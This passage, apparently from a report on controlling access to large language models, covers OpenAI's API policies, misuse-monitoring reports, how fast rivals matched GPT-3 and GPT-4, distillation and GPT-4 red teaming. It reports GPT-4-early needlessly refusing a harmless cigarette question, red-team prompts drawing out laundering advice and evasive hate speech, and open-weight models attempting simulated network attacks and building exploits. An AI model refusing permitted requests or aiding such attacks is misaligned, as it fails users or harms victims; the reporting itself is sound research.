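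By then OpenAI had also changed its mind about open-ended chatbots. In 2021 it discouraged customers from building them with GPT-3, but in November 2022 it launched its own, ChatGPT. Snap, an early customer for the new model, was adding a general chatbot to Snapchat, which had 750 million monthly users. OpenAI had meanwhile trained its models to refuse some requests, which may have justified part of the change. The commercial reasons were just as strong, because general chatbots turned out to be what people most wanted.

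The quotas also became less of a barrier. Customers once had to apply for larger ones, but OpenAI's *Production best practices* now says that developers' limits will rise automatically as they use the service more. This protects against sudden large-scale abuse by a new account, but it does not require anyone at OpenAI to ask what a growing customer is doing.

### Who decides what is allowed

OpenAI alone wrote, enforced and relaxed these rules. The players of AI Dungeon had no say in the filter, and a developer whose product failed the review had to persuade the same company that had rejected it. Structured access therefore concentrates power in the company that controls the model, which may also have a financial interest in the outcome. A researcher whom Shevlane calls Jan said that OpenAI had taken on "a very strong responsibility" for how everyone would use its model.

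Shevlane replies that publishing the weights would not put the public in charge either. Each person could use the model as they liked but would gain no say over what others did with it. A community that wanted to forbid some use could no longer enforce its decision. If democratic control means deciding together how people may use a technology, publishing the weights makes it harder.

He also doubts that free access would mainly help the weak. If everyone could get handcuffs, the police would still have the legal right to arrest others. An employee who has software for monitoring workers cannot install it on the boss's computer. Many AI tools are most useful to those who already have money, data or authority. A developer that controls access could refuse to serve a repressive government.

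This is a good answer to the claim that open weights automatically spread power, but it does not show that a company should decide who gets access. A developer that can refuse access to a repressive government can also grant it, or refuse a competitor. Shevlane accepts that the arrangement needs outside rules. Governments or independent civil bodies could set standards for which capabilities developers may offer and to whom, much as governments forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. He also proposes a shared hosting service, where experts would make consistent decisions about access to models from many developers. This would suit university laboratories, which often cannot afford to run their own API.

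None of these outside bodies governed access to GPT-3. Once other companies offered similar models, customers could switch, which limited OpenAI's power over them. But this protects customers only if the rivals have different rules, and such rivals also make it harder for any one developer to prevent misuse.

### What outside researchers could study

Another objection is that scientists cannot properly examine a model they can reach only through an API. If scientists understand powerful models less well, developers may build more dangerous ones by mistake. Connor Leahy wanted researchers to have the weights for this reason.

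OpenAI tried to let academics in by giving some of them free use of GPT-3, with an early preference for work on fairness and representation. Cameron told Shevlane that more than 15 universities had joined within months of the launch, compared with the four outside institutions that had studied the full GPT-2. One group used GPT-3 so much that it was the API's third-biggest customer for a couple of weeks, and OpenAI had to tell it, with some embarrassment, how much its free experiments were costing.

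Researchers used this access to measure how well GPT-3 solved high-school maths problems and how truthfully it answered questions, and found that it reproduced prejudice against Muslims. Others studied why giving it examples improved its answers. OpenAI's staff had tried to get GPT-3 to write software, but customers got much more out of it by phrasing their requests better.

Shevlane lists five things that researchers could not do as well through the API as with a downloaded model:

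- They had to ration their experiments to stay within a quota.
- They could not inspect the weights, or the activity inside the model as it processed a text.
- They could fine-tune the model but could not change particular weights to test what those did.
- They could not search the training data, so they could not tell whether an impressive answer was new or copied.
- They could not compare versions from different stages of training to see when an ability appeared.

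The second limit ruled out some of Leahy's own work. Using models his group had trained, he tested how well the internal activity at each layer of the network could predict qualities such as rudeness or humour. The predictions improved layer by layer, then collapsed at the last one. Much of the information the model had computed about a text was therefore missing from its final stage, which is all that most API users see.

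The puzzles the programmer gave John in AI Dungeon show the same difficulty. GPT-3 got some of them wrong, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, suggested that it might have been able to answer correctly but was writing what John would have said. Nobody could tell from the replies alone whether he was right. An auditor who can only send text and read the answers can prove that a model sometimes does something harmful, but would have to try every possible request to show that it never will.

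Robin's defence was that most researchers who study the insides of models do not need the largest ones, since so much about small models is still not understood. That was fair in 2021, but the argument is weaker for abilities that appear only in large models. OpenAI later made outsiders' work even harder by launching GPT-4 without disclosing the model's size or describing how it had put together the training data.

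A developer could allow much deeper study without giving the weights away. Shevlane suggests that researchers could send the developer an analysis program, which it would run on the model and return the results. The developer could also let approved researchers look inside the model if they agreed to keep certain details private, offer a search tool for the training data, or make versions from different points in training available through the API. Each of these would take the developer time and might reveal something useful to a competitor. But researchers who cannot study a model have more reason to build and publish one like it. Hugging Face gave this as a motive for BigScience, a project in which researchers from many institutions set out to build an open model.

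Shevlane also thinks OpenAI missed a simpler opportunity. It knew which applications people had built and how much each one used GPT-3, but it published no general analysis of them. Researchers mostly tested harms they could imagine a text generator causing, such as propaganda. With figures on actual use, they might have found, for example, that most of the traffic came from customer service or legal searches, and studied the effects there.

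### What monitoring catches now

Since early 2024 OpenAI has published regular reports on the misuse it finds. They deal mostly with ChatGPT accounts, but the method is the same as with the API. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) described ten cases of hacking, covert propaganda and fraud, four of them probably from China. The ten cases included a fake-job scheme and a network in the Philippines that appeared to be flooding social media with comments.

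OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of a scam. The company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer who were running a fake dating agency, very probably from Cambodia. Advertisements aimed at Indonesian men led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. Staff then used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pushed the victims into ever larger payments. Some of the scammers asked it for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". The group also used it for accounts and for daily reports on how much money they expected to extract from each man.

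Judging by their messages, the scammers were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not confirm this. OpenAI's monitoring stopped them from using its models, but apparently only after they had robbed many people. The production review had been meant to catch customers like the one who used the API. A reviewer who asked to try out a romantic receptionist might have grown suspicious, although a careful criminal would have submitted a more respectable-looking product.

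In another case, a user connected with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Investigators found matching hashtags and cartoons online, most of which hardly anyone had seen. The user's other reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen running on the operators' own computers.

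A refusal from one company does little to stop people who can download another model. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* noted that more offenders were using several models at once. One Russian propaganda group returned after an earlier OpenAI ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators.

Monitoring is more useful as a source of intelligence. The Chinese official revealed how a campaign that ran mostly on other software worked, and OpenAI could then look for traces of it elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a similar case from August 2026, in which an inquiry into AI-written social media posts led the company to a fake Israeli think tank run from Russia. A developer that had published its model's weights could not have learned about either campaign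 this way.

Most of the propaganda in these reports reached few people, and using AI seems to have made little difference to the size of its audience. In one Russian case from the February report, a user generated seven tweets with a single request. The most popular was seen over 150,000 times and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular was seen 57 times and came from an account with 827.

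The latest cases are more serious. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI reported on a Russian and an Iranian operation and placed them at levels 4 and 5 on a six-point severity scale. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that they were the first influence campaigns OpenAI had described as high-impact. The Iranian group invented journalists and placed their articles in the media. The Russians used ChatGPT to help run a fake research centre in Latin America and to forge leaked documents. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) adds that they hired local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for, and that much of what the centre published was the researchers' own work.

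These operations resemble Porr's blog on a larger scale. A classifier cannot determine from an article about foreign policy whether its author is real or invented, so investigators have to connect the article with accounts, websites and people outside the model. OpenAI evidently now has staff who do this, which it did not manage to do with Porr in 2020. But it chooses which cases to publish and cannot count those it never found, so readers cannot tell from its reports what share of misuse it catches.

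### The dispute over iterative deployment

OpenAI's policy of releasing systems early and correcting them from experience is known as iterative deployment. Sam Altman defended it in 2021, saying he did not believe it would work for a company to build an extremely powerful AI in isolation, become sure that it is safe and then switch it on. Shevlane argues more generally that people usually learn what a technology does to society only after it has spread too far to withdraw, whereas an API lets a developer learn from use while it can still change the terms.

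AI Dungeon illustrates the policy well, since OpenAI had not foreseen the abusive stories and might never have discovered the problem in the laboratory. The argument for the policy is weaker for harms that build up slowly. A classifier can flag an abusive story within seconds, but establishing how chatbots affect education or employment would take years of research, and by then millions of people might depend on them.

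In March 2025, OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment" described progress towards AGI as continuous and presented iterative deployment as the way to make it safe. It attributed the company's caution over GPT-2 in 2019 to an older view that AGI would arrive in one sudden leap. OpenAI argued that, under that view, developers could prepare only by treating present systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power".

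Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had worked on the GPT-2 release and objected strongly to the company's new account of it. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that Brundage said OpenAI had already practiced iterative deployment with GPT-2, releasing it in steps and sharing what it learned at each one, and that this had not depended on a belief in sudden leaps. He feared that the new account would place the burden of proof on anyone who urged caution, so that OpenAI would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

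The record from 2019 mostly supports Brundage, since OpenAI did look for misuse between releases. The company's statement has some basis, because its staff were partly rehearsing for stronger models. But rehearsing for danger makes sense whether a developer expects it to come gradually or all at once.

Brundage's worry about the burden of proof also applies to the API. The production review had required developers to show in advance that their products were acceptable. After March 2023 they could launch first, and OpenAI had to find the problems. Letting customers launch first is practical for a service with a huge number of them, most of whom are harmless. It is riskier as a rule for releasing the models themselves, since a new model may be able to do damage that earlier models could not.

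Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases systems very often and changes little each time. He thought some of OpenAI's new systems could differ greatly from earlier ones, and he was not convinced by the company's argument that each step would have little effect. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, called the policy "reckless experimenting on the public" and said gradual release may expose people to harmful abilities before the developer has dealt with them.

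Trager's point fits the history of GPT-3. Nobody could have told from observing GPT-2 that its much larger successor would write working software. OpenAI could withdraw access if a new ability proved dangerous, but that would not undo what users had already done with it. When a new model is a large jump from the last, its developer has to find the worst problems before customers get access.

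## How long rivals took to match and openly release such models

OpenAI could enforce its rules for GPT-3 only on people who had no other way to get a similar model. A spammer whose account it closed would lose little if an equally good model were free to download. This is why Shevlane's idea of structured access includes controls on reproduction.

A developer's restrictions can hold even when other laboratories have equal models, as long as they all keep the weights private and set similar rules, because a banned customer then has nowhere better to go. If even one laboratory publishes its weights, that customer has an alternative. Robin, the OpenAI employee, told Shevlane that an open version of GPT-3 could undercut the company's restrictions, particularly "on the low end of the ethical scale". How long OpenAI's control lasted therefore depended on how soon a rival could build an equal model,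 and on how soon after that somebody released one.

### The compute moat

OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, roughly 125 times the 2.5 × 10²¹ it had used for GPT-2. The students who rebuilt GPT-2 got their computing free from Google, but a donation 125 times as large was much less likely. Shevlane calls this barrier to replication a "compute moat". When few organisations can afford to train a certain kind of model, they can control what people do with it, and there are fewer developers to regulate or coordinate.

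According to Robin, computing power was the scarcest ingredient of GPT-3. Its design was close to GPT-2's, and assembling the training text took some expertise but was less of an obstacle. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, relied more on what Robin called "algorithmic secret sauce".

GPT-3's size also reduced demand for its weights, because few people could have run it. Connor Leahy estimated that the necessary hardware would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. When his group published a model with only 2.7 billion weights, users constantly complained that even this was too big.

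OpenAI's staff did not expect the company's moat against rivals to last. Cameron called it "tiny" and thought it would last "a year, at best". Robin thought it might widen later if the cost of such experiments rose from the millions of dollars spent on GPT-3 to billions in five or ten years, because no cloud company would then provide the computing as a favour.

### The replication of GPT-3

Leahy helped lead EleutherAI, a loose group of volunteers who set out to rebuild GPT-3 and publish it. He had rebuilt GPT-2 alone. That model fitted on a single graphics processor (GPU), but GPT-3 was so large that the volunteers had to split it across many machines. Leahy told Shevlane that five to ten good engineers could do this with free software from Microsoft.

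The volunteers' main problem was getting enough chips. Google's free computing scheme could not provide them, and by December 2020 the group was ready to give up. Then CoreWeave, a former Bitcoin-mining company moving into cloud computing, offered a deal. EleutherAI would test CoreWeave's hardware and work out what such training required. In return, CoreWeave would buy the equipment and let the volunteers train their model on it and give the model away. In April 2021 Leahy said that CoreWeave had ordered hundreds of GPUs, but a global chip shortage was delaying delivery.

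EleutherAI released a model with 6 billion weights in the summer of 2021 and one with 20 billion in February 2022. GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained two years earlier, was almost nine times as large as the second model.

Richer laboratories caught up much sooner. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, written for Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier examined GPT-3 and eight similar models. He dates the first better model, DeepMind's Gopher, to December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. DeepMind kept Gopher private and did not describe it in public for another year. Shevlane lists other unreleased research models from Microsoft and NVIDIA, from Huawei in China and from a South Korean company. From the end of 2020, OpenAI's control over this kind of model therefore depended on rivals keeping their models private as well as on the cost of training.

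Meta ended that arrangement in May 2022 with OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3 with the same number of weights. Across 14 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), its accuracy was on average about 2% worse than GPT-3's, according to Rethink Priorities. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and Cottier estimates that hundreds to thousands could get approval. BigScience, the open project that Hugging Face had supported, soon published BLOOM, a similar model that anyone could download. In August, Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI announced GLM-130B, which was probably better than GPT-3. In his summary, Cottier describes its weights as open to anyone in one place and as requiring approval in another. In mid-November 2022, Cottier was still 90% confident that no model clearly better than GPT-3 was available for anyone to download immediately.

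OpenAI's control of GPT-3-level models therefore lasted about two years, twice as long as Cameron had predicted. But he was roughly right about how long a well-funded rival would take to build an equal model. OpenAI's control lasted a second year because the companies that had such models chose not to publish them.

Requiring approval proved a weak safeguard. Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA models in early 2023, and the weights leaked almost immediately, as Matuschak records in *LLaMa*.

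### What secrecy delayed

Cottier estimates that the computing for GPT-3's final training run cost OpenAI about $12 million, with a range of $5 million to $33 million. Meta's run two years later cost about $1.7 million, roughly a seventh as much. Including failed attempts and preliminary experiments, the totals were about $49 million for OpenAI and $6 million for Meta. Much of the difference came from newer chips, which were up to six times as efficient. Engineers could also use more published methods and free software. According to Rethink Priorities, computing was the biggest obstacle to building such a model, followed by expertise, while the raw training text cost well under a million dollars.

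OpenAI did not publish its training code, but this slowed others only slightly. Cottier's best guess is that the lack of open code delayed EleutherAI by two months and Meta by two weeks. The lack of ready-made training data delayed EleutherAI by another month. But OpenAI's paper disclosed its training settings, which saved EleutherAI about a month of experiments.

Keeping the weights private made far more difference to people without much money than to well-funded companies. Until OPT-175B was released, anyone outside OpenAI and Microsoft who wanted their own copy of a model like GPT-3 had to train one. Cottier was 85% confident that only technology companies with more than $10 million, or their partners, had done so. The spammers and propagandists OpenAI was worried about were not among them.

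Withholding the weights did little to slow Google and DeepMind, which already had the engineers, data and chips. According to Rethink Priorities, they had lacked only the knowledge of how useful such a model would be, which OpenAI's papers gave them. Cottier guesses that without those papers it would have taken about six months for anyone else to discover this, with a plausible range of one to 18 months. He also estimates that OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper by four months and DeepMind delayed the Gopher paper by nine, and thinks both delays probably slowed the spread of such models significantly. OpenAI's delay in publishing, which Cameron said "doesn't really count", may therefore have held back its strongest competitors more than withholding the weights did.

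Using a model was cheap once its weights were available. Cottier calculates that someone with BLOOM could have produced 150 million English words in a day for $240 in computing, compared with $4,000 through OpenAI's API. Producing as much text as 1% of all tweets for a year would have cost about $160,000 in computing and $250,000 in salaries. A government's propaganda office could easily afford that, and no developer could have monitored the model's use.

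These figures are rough. Cottier warns that his estimates often span a factor of ten and that he generalises from a few cases.

### How long GPT-4 stayed ahead

Competitors needed about a year to catch up with GPT-4. In March 2024 Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, noted that GPT-4 was over a year old and that "it took that year for anyone else to catch up". A new version of GPT-4 was back in first place by 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Updated GPT-4 is ahead of Claude 3 Opus in the Chatbot Arena* (2024). Since OpenAI kept updating GPT-4, a rival may have matched the original version somewhat earlier. Users' votes are also a poor guide to how much harm a model could do, because they reflect which answers people liked.

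The first downloadable model to match GPT-4 was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4's launch. In Matuschak's comparison, Llama scored 88.6% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, two points above the original GPT-4. On HumanEval, a programming test, it scored 89%, 22 points above GPT-4, and even a version with only 8 billion weights beat GPT-4. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports a similar delay on another benchmark, WeirdML, where open-weight models took more than a year to reach GPT-4's level.

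| | GPT-3 (paper in May 2020) | GPT-4 (launch in March 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| First private model to match it | Gopher, December 2020 (7 months) | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 (12 months) |
| First match with weights available | OPT-175B, May 2022 (23 months; researchers had to apply) | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 (16 months) |
| Time between the two | 16 months | 4 months |

GPT-4 was harder to match than GPT-3, unsurprisingly for a more expensive model about which OpenAI disclosed less. But once a rival had matched it with a private model, an open-weight equivalent followed much faster than it had for GPT-3. Meta had the money to train frontier models and was now willing to let anyone download them, so OpenAI could no longer count on its richest competitors to keep such models private.

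### Estimating the wait from budgets

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how long a compute moat should last. Suppose the leader spends an amount *C* to train a model, and the cost of reaching the same capability falls *g*-fold each year. After *t* years, an equal model costs *C*/*g*ᵗ. A rival whose budget is *C*/*k* can afford it once *g*ᵗ = *k*, so the wait in years is

*t* = ln *k* / ln *g*.

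*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. At that rate (*g* = 6), a rival with a tenth of the leader's budget waits 2.30/1.79, or 1.3 years, and each further tenfold difference in budget adds another 1.3 years. If the cost of a leading model rose from millions of dollars to billions, as Robin imagined, a group whose budget stayed in the millions would fall less than four years behind.

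The formula assumes that the rival learns of every improvement immediately, has capable engineers and starts training as soon as it can afford to. It also ignores the months that training takes. These simplifications make the estimate too short, but it can be too long if the rival's budget grows, chips become cheaper or the rival can learn from the leader's own model.

In three cases, the resources rivals used differed widely from OpenAI's. Meta's copy of GPT-3 cost a seventh as much as the original. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, while Matuschak gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Meta's Llama 3.1, nearly twice as many. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, followed OpenAI's o1, the first "reasoning model", which works through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates, speculatively,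 that o1 took ten times as much computation as R1. According to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), R1 came out 130 days after a proprietary model first reached its score.

| Leader and follower | Leader's spending divided by follower's | Wait according to the formula (*g* = 6) | Observed wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and OPT-175B | 7 (in dollars) | 1.1 years | 1.9 years |
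| GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B | 0.55 (in operations) | None | 1.3 years |
| o1 and DeepSeek-R1 | About 10 (in operations) | 1.3 years | 0.4 years |

Meta could have paid for a model like GPT-3 in 2020, and to match GPT-4 it spent more on computation than OpenAI had, so a shortage of money doesn't explain either of its delays. It still had to decide that such a model was worth building, then obtain the chips and learn to train at that scale. DeepSeek was much faster than the formula suggests because OpenAI had found a new method that others could quickly reproduce once they knew it worked. The formula is more useful for groups that are short of money, such as EleutherAI, than for predicting when a rich company will publish an equal model.

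### The gap in 2026

By 2026 the best open-weight models were between three and eight months behind the best proprietary ones, depending on who measured and how. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, estimated in May that the lag had averaged four months since January. That month the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. Raschka used another combined index to find when a proprietary model had first matched each open-weight leader's score. On 3 December the best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

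The estimates disagree partly because they rely on different tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro was comparable to American models only two months old. It did worse on unpublished tests that CAISI also used. *How far behind are open models* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and its training data may contain the answers, so the shorter estimates probably understate how far open-weight models lag.

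The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* argues that the gap moves in cycles, in which a leading laboratory finds a new method and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. These comparisons also cover only models the public can use. As Raschka points out, the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make their actual lead longer.

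For misuse, the gap in particular dangerous skills matters more than the overall gap. The UK's AI Security Institute tested models on hacking tasks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, was four to seven months behind the frontier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, in October. The two studies used different tests, so they do not show that the gap has widened.

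| Source | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking only | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

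AISI describes the lag as preparation time. People who defend computer networks can use the best proprietary models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download anything as good. Access rules therefore have some value even if an open-weight equivalent is certain to arrive, but defenders have a lot to do in a few months.

A downloadable model can also be dangerous while it is well behind the leading models. In a joint test by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a more practical demonstration from October, in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks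 from security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

### Distillation

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI. For a rival with a tenth of the leader's budget, the formula above gives a wait of about 15 months, but the measured gap is much shorter. The formula would give a four-month lag for a rival with more than half the leader's budget.

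One possible explanation is distillation, or training on another model's answers, which mainly helps whoever is behind. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that it reduces the computation needed several times over. If the reduction were fivefold, to take an illustrative figure, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to a twofold one and the formula would give a wait of four to five months. Epoch AI also considered two other explanations, that poorer laboratories invent better methods or copy those of the leaders, but neither seemed likely to close a tenfold gap, since rich laboratories invent at least as much and can copy too.

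In experiments with DeepSeek-R1, distillation transferred more of the model's performance in mathematics than in science. A smaller model from Alibaba's Qwen family, trained on R1's answers, scored 94.3% on a mathematics benchmark, against R1's 97.3%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 62.1% against R1's 71.5%, and a much smaller Qwen model scored 33.8%. Epoch AI says that distilled models may do well on particular tests but worse in general, and that a company probably still needs to train a reasoning model extensively by trial and error.

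American accusations have centred on Chinese companies. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude, while about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. In 2021, Robin thought only OpenAI's largest customers could gather enough text to copy GPT-3 this way. A hundred billion tokens is roughly 75 billion words, more than GPT-3 generated for all its customers in two weeks that March.

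In the summer of 2026 Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argued that Kimi K3's poor hacking results supported the charge. The model could have done poorly because it learned from Claude's answers to ordinary requests but saw few about hacking. However, the results would be explained equally well if Moonshot had less computing power or had not concentrated on hacking, so they are weak evidence of distillation.

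Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* rejects distillation as the main explanation. It credits Moonshot with careful work on data, algorithms and tools, and says distillation played a relatively small part at most. Both sides could be partly right, because the amount of text a company collected does not show how much that text improved its model. Moonshot could settle the question by training the same model without the disputed text, but outsiders cannot run that experiment.

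If distillation works even moderately well, an API protects a model less than its developer might hope. OpenAI can keep GPT-4's weights on its own servers, but competitors could still train their models on the answers it sells. It can look for suspicious accounts and limit how much each customer uses, but this may annoy legitimate customers. Epoch AI notes that leading companies could also reserve their best models for themselves or for selected customers, which would make distillation harder but lose them sales.

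### Who publishes weights and who uses them

Cottier was 70% confident in 2022 that OpenAI, Google and DeepMind would publish less of their work in future. This was a good forecast, since all of them now keep their best models private. But their restraint matters less when other capable developers publish, and several of those have changed their minds about whether to do so. Epoch AI recounts that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for open models in July 2024, but the company later backed away from them. Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, is available only through an API. Baidu moved towards openness and published the weights of ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek's example.

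On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of language models for the first time since GPT-2. It said the new models, gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version, would help organisations that could not afford proprietary ones and give the world an American-made alternative. OpenAI also had a commercial reason, since developers who wanted downloadable models were otherwise likely to choose Chinese ones.

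The release of gpt-oss-120b put little at risk, because better models were apparently already available. It scores about 141 on Epoch AI's index, while a Qwen model that Alibaba published in July scores 146 and DeepSeek's May version of R1 scores 142, though the margins of error overlap. GPT-5, which OpenAI launched two days later and kept behind its API, scores 150. OpenAI had followed the same policy in 2019, when it published the full GPT-2 after others had released larger models.

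Many customers now choose open weights because they are cheap. Augusto Marietti, who runs the software company Kong, said that their use had surged because the leading proprietary models were "too expensive", according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. In AISI's tests, one long hacking attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

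The US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 but decided against one, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Most businesses that switch to open models presumably want to save money rather than escape usage rules, but if they run the models themselves, the developer no longer monitors their use.

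## What OpenAI tested and changed before launching GPT-4

OpenAI could still decide how its own model would respond to a harmful request, whatever other companies published. It had relied mainly on controls outside the model for GPT-3, such as choosing customers and monitoring their traffic, but it put much more effort into changing the model itself for GPT-4. GPT-4's initial training ended in August 2022, and OpenAI spent much of the time until the launch on 14 March 2023 looking for dangerous behaviour and training the model to avoid it.

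OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, which describes the model's risks, tests and safeguards, is the main record of this work. Because OpenAI was describing its own product, the failures it admits are stronger evidence than the successes it reports.

### The early and launch versions

OpenAI compared two versions of GPT-4. GPT-4-early had enough fine-tuning to follow instructions but few safety measures. GPT-4-launch, the version customers received, had further training to make it more helpful and less harmful. OpenAI did not use the raw model for the comparison because the outside testers found it hard to work with.

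When a tester asked how to launder money without being caught, GPT-4-early gave a detailed answer, while GPT-4-launch apologised and declined. OpenAI published a series of such pairs and said it had picked them to illustrate particular dangers. They show that GPT-4-early could fail in these ways, but they can't be used to estimate how often it did.

GPT-4-early was also sometimes too cautious. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the example of a user asking where to find cheap cigarettes. The early model refused because cigarettes are harmful. A later version advised against smoking, then suggested discount tobacconists and duty-free shops. OpenAI therefore had to reduce both harmful answers and needless refusals. The easiest way to reduce harmful answers is to make the model refuse more requests, but this increases needless refusals, which tests for harmful content don't detect.

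The launch version, GPT-4-launch, still made serious mistakes. When a tester asked for an antisemitic message worded so that Twitter would not remove it, the model wrote one expressing dislike for Jews. OpenAI's staff ran their own adversarial tests of this version on 10 March 2023, four days before the launch, though they had tested similar versions earlier.

### The outside experts

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for red teaming in August 2022, and more than 50 eventually took part. Their fields included chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, disinformation, law, healthcare, education, economics and AI alignment, the problem of making a system pursue the goals its developers intend. OpenAI chose fields where earlier models had caused problems or where people were increasingly interested in using such models.

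The experts worked with early versions of GPT-4 and later with versions that had some of the new safeguards. Paul Röttger, who worked on a tool for detecting toxic content, described the process to Sifted, a news site about European startups. He asked the model for things like extremist recruitment messages and graphic violence, and reported when it produced them. After OpenAI dealt with a problem, he tested the model again.

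OpenAI used the expert testers' prompts in training and collected extra examples to teach the model to refuse questions about making dangerous chemicals. The testers' findings also helped it decide which automatic tests to build. In these tests, OpenAI gave the model a set of prompts meant to draw out hate speech, advice on self-harm or help with crime, and used classifiers and human reviewers to judge the answers. It could then repeat the tests on each new version, which it could not easily do with the 50 testers.

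The experts tested GPT-4 over six months, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023), but Information Age's *Capability testing of GPT-4 revealed, as EU regulatory pressure persists* reports that each person spent only 10 to 40 hours on the work. Most of those who spoke to the Financial Times were paid about $100 an hour. For 50 people, the total would be 500 to 2,000 hours, costing at most about $200,000 at that rate. The whole group therefore spent no more than about one person's working year on a very wide range of subjects.

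OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of experts affected what they found. Most had ties to English-speaking Western countries and had advanced degrees or industry experience, so they probably concentrated on the dangers that universities and AI companies already worried about. (For GPT-4o in 2024, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, the company used more than 100 outside testers who spoke 45 languages between them.)

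Some testers thought the exercise was too limited. Aviv Ovadya, a researcher at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says* that such testing had to go further. Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had tested whether GPT-4 could help criminals. She said in CSET's *OpenAI’s red team* that systems behave differently in real use, so testing has to continue after release. She also wanted a public register of incidents, like those for consumer fraud. OpenAI stated that taking part in the testing did not mean endorsing its launch plans.

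### What the tests found

The testers used both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines to research nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. They found that GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. According to OpenAI, the model was most useful to people without scientific training, because it could find public but obscure information and explain it. But its answers were often vague, impractical or wrong, especially when they were long or had many steps. Anyone trying to build a weapon would also need materials and equipment that are hard to get. The testers did not estimate how likely anyone was to use GPT-4 for this.

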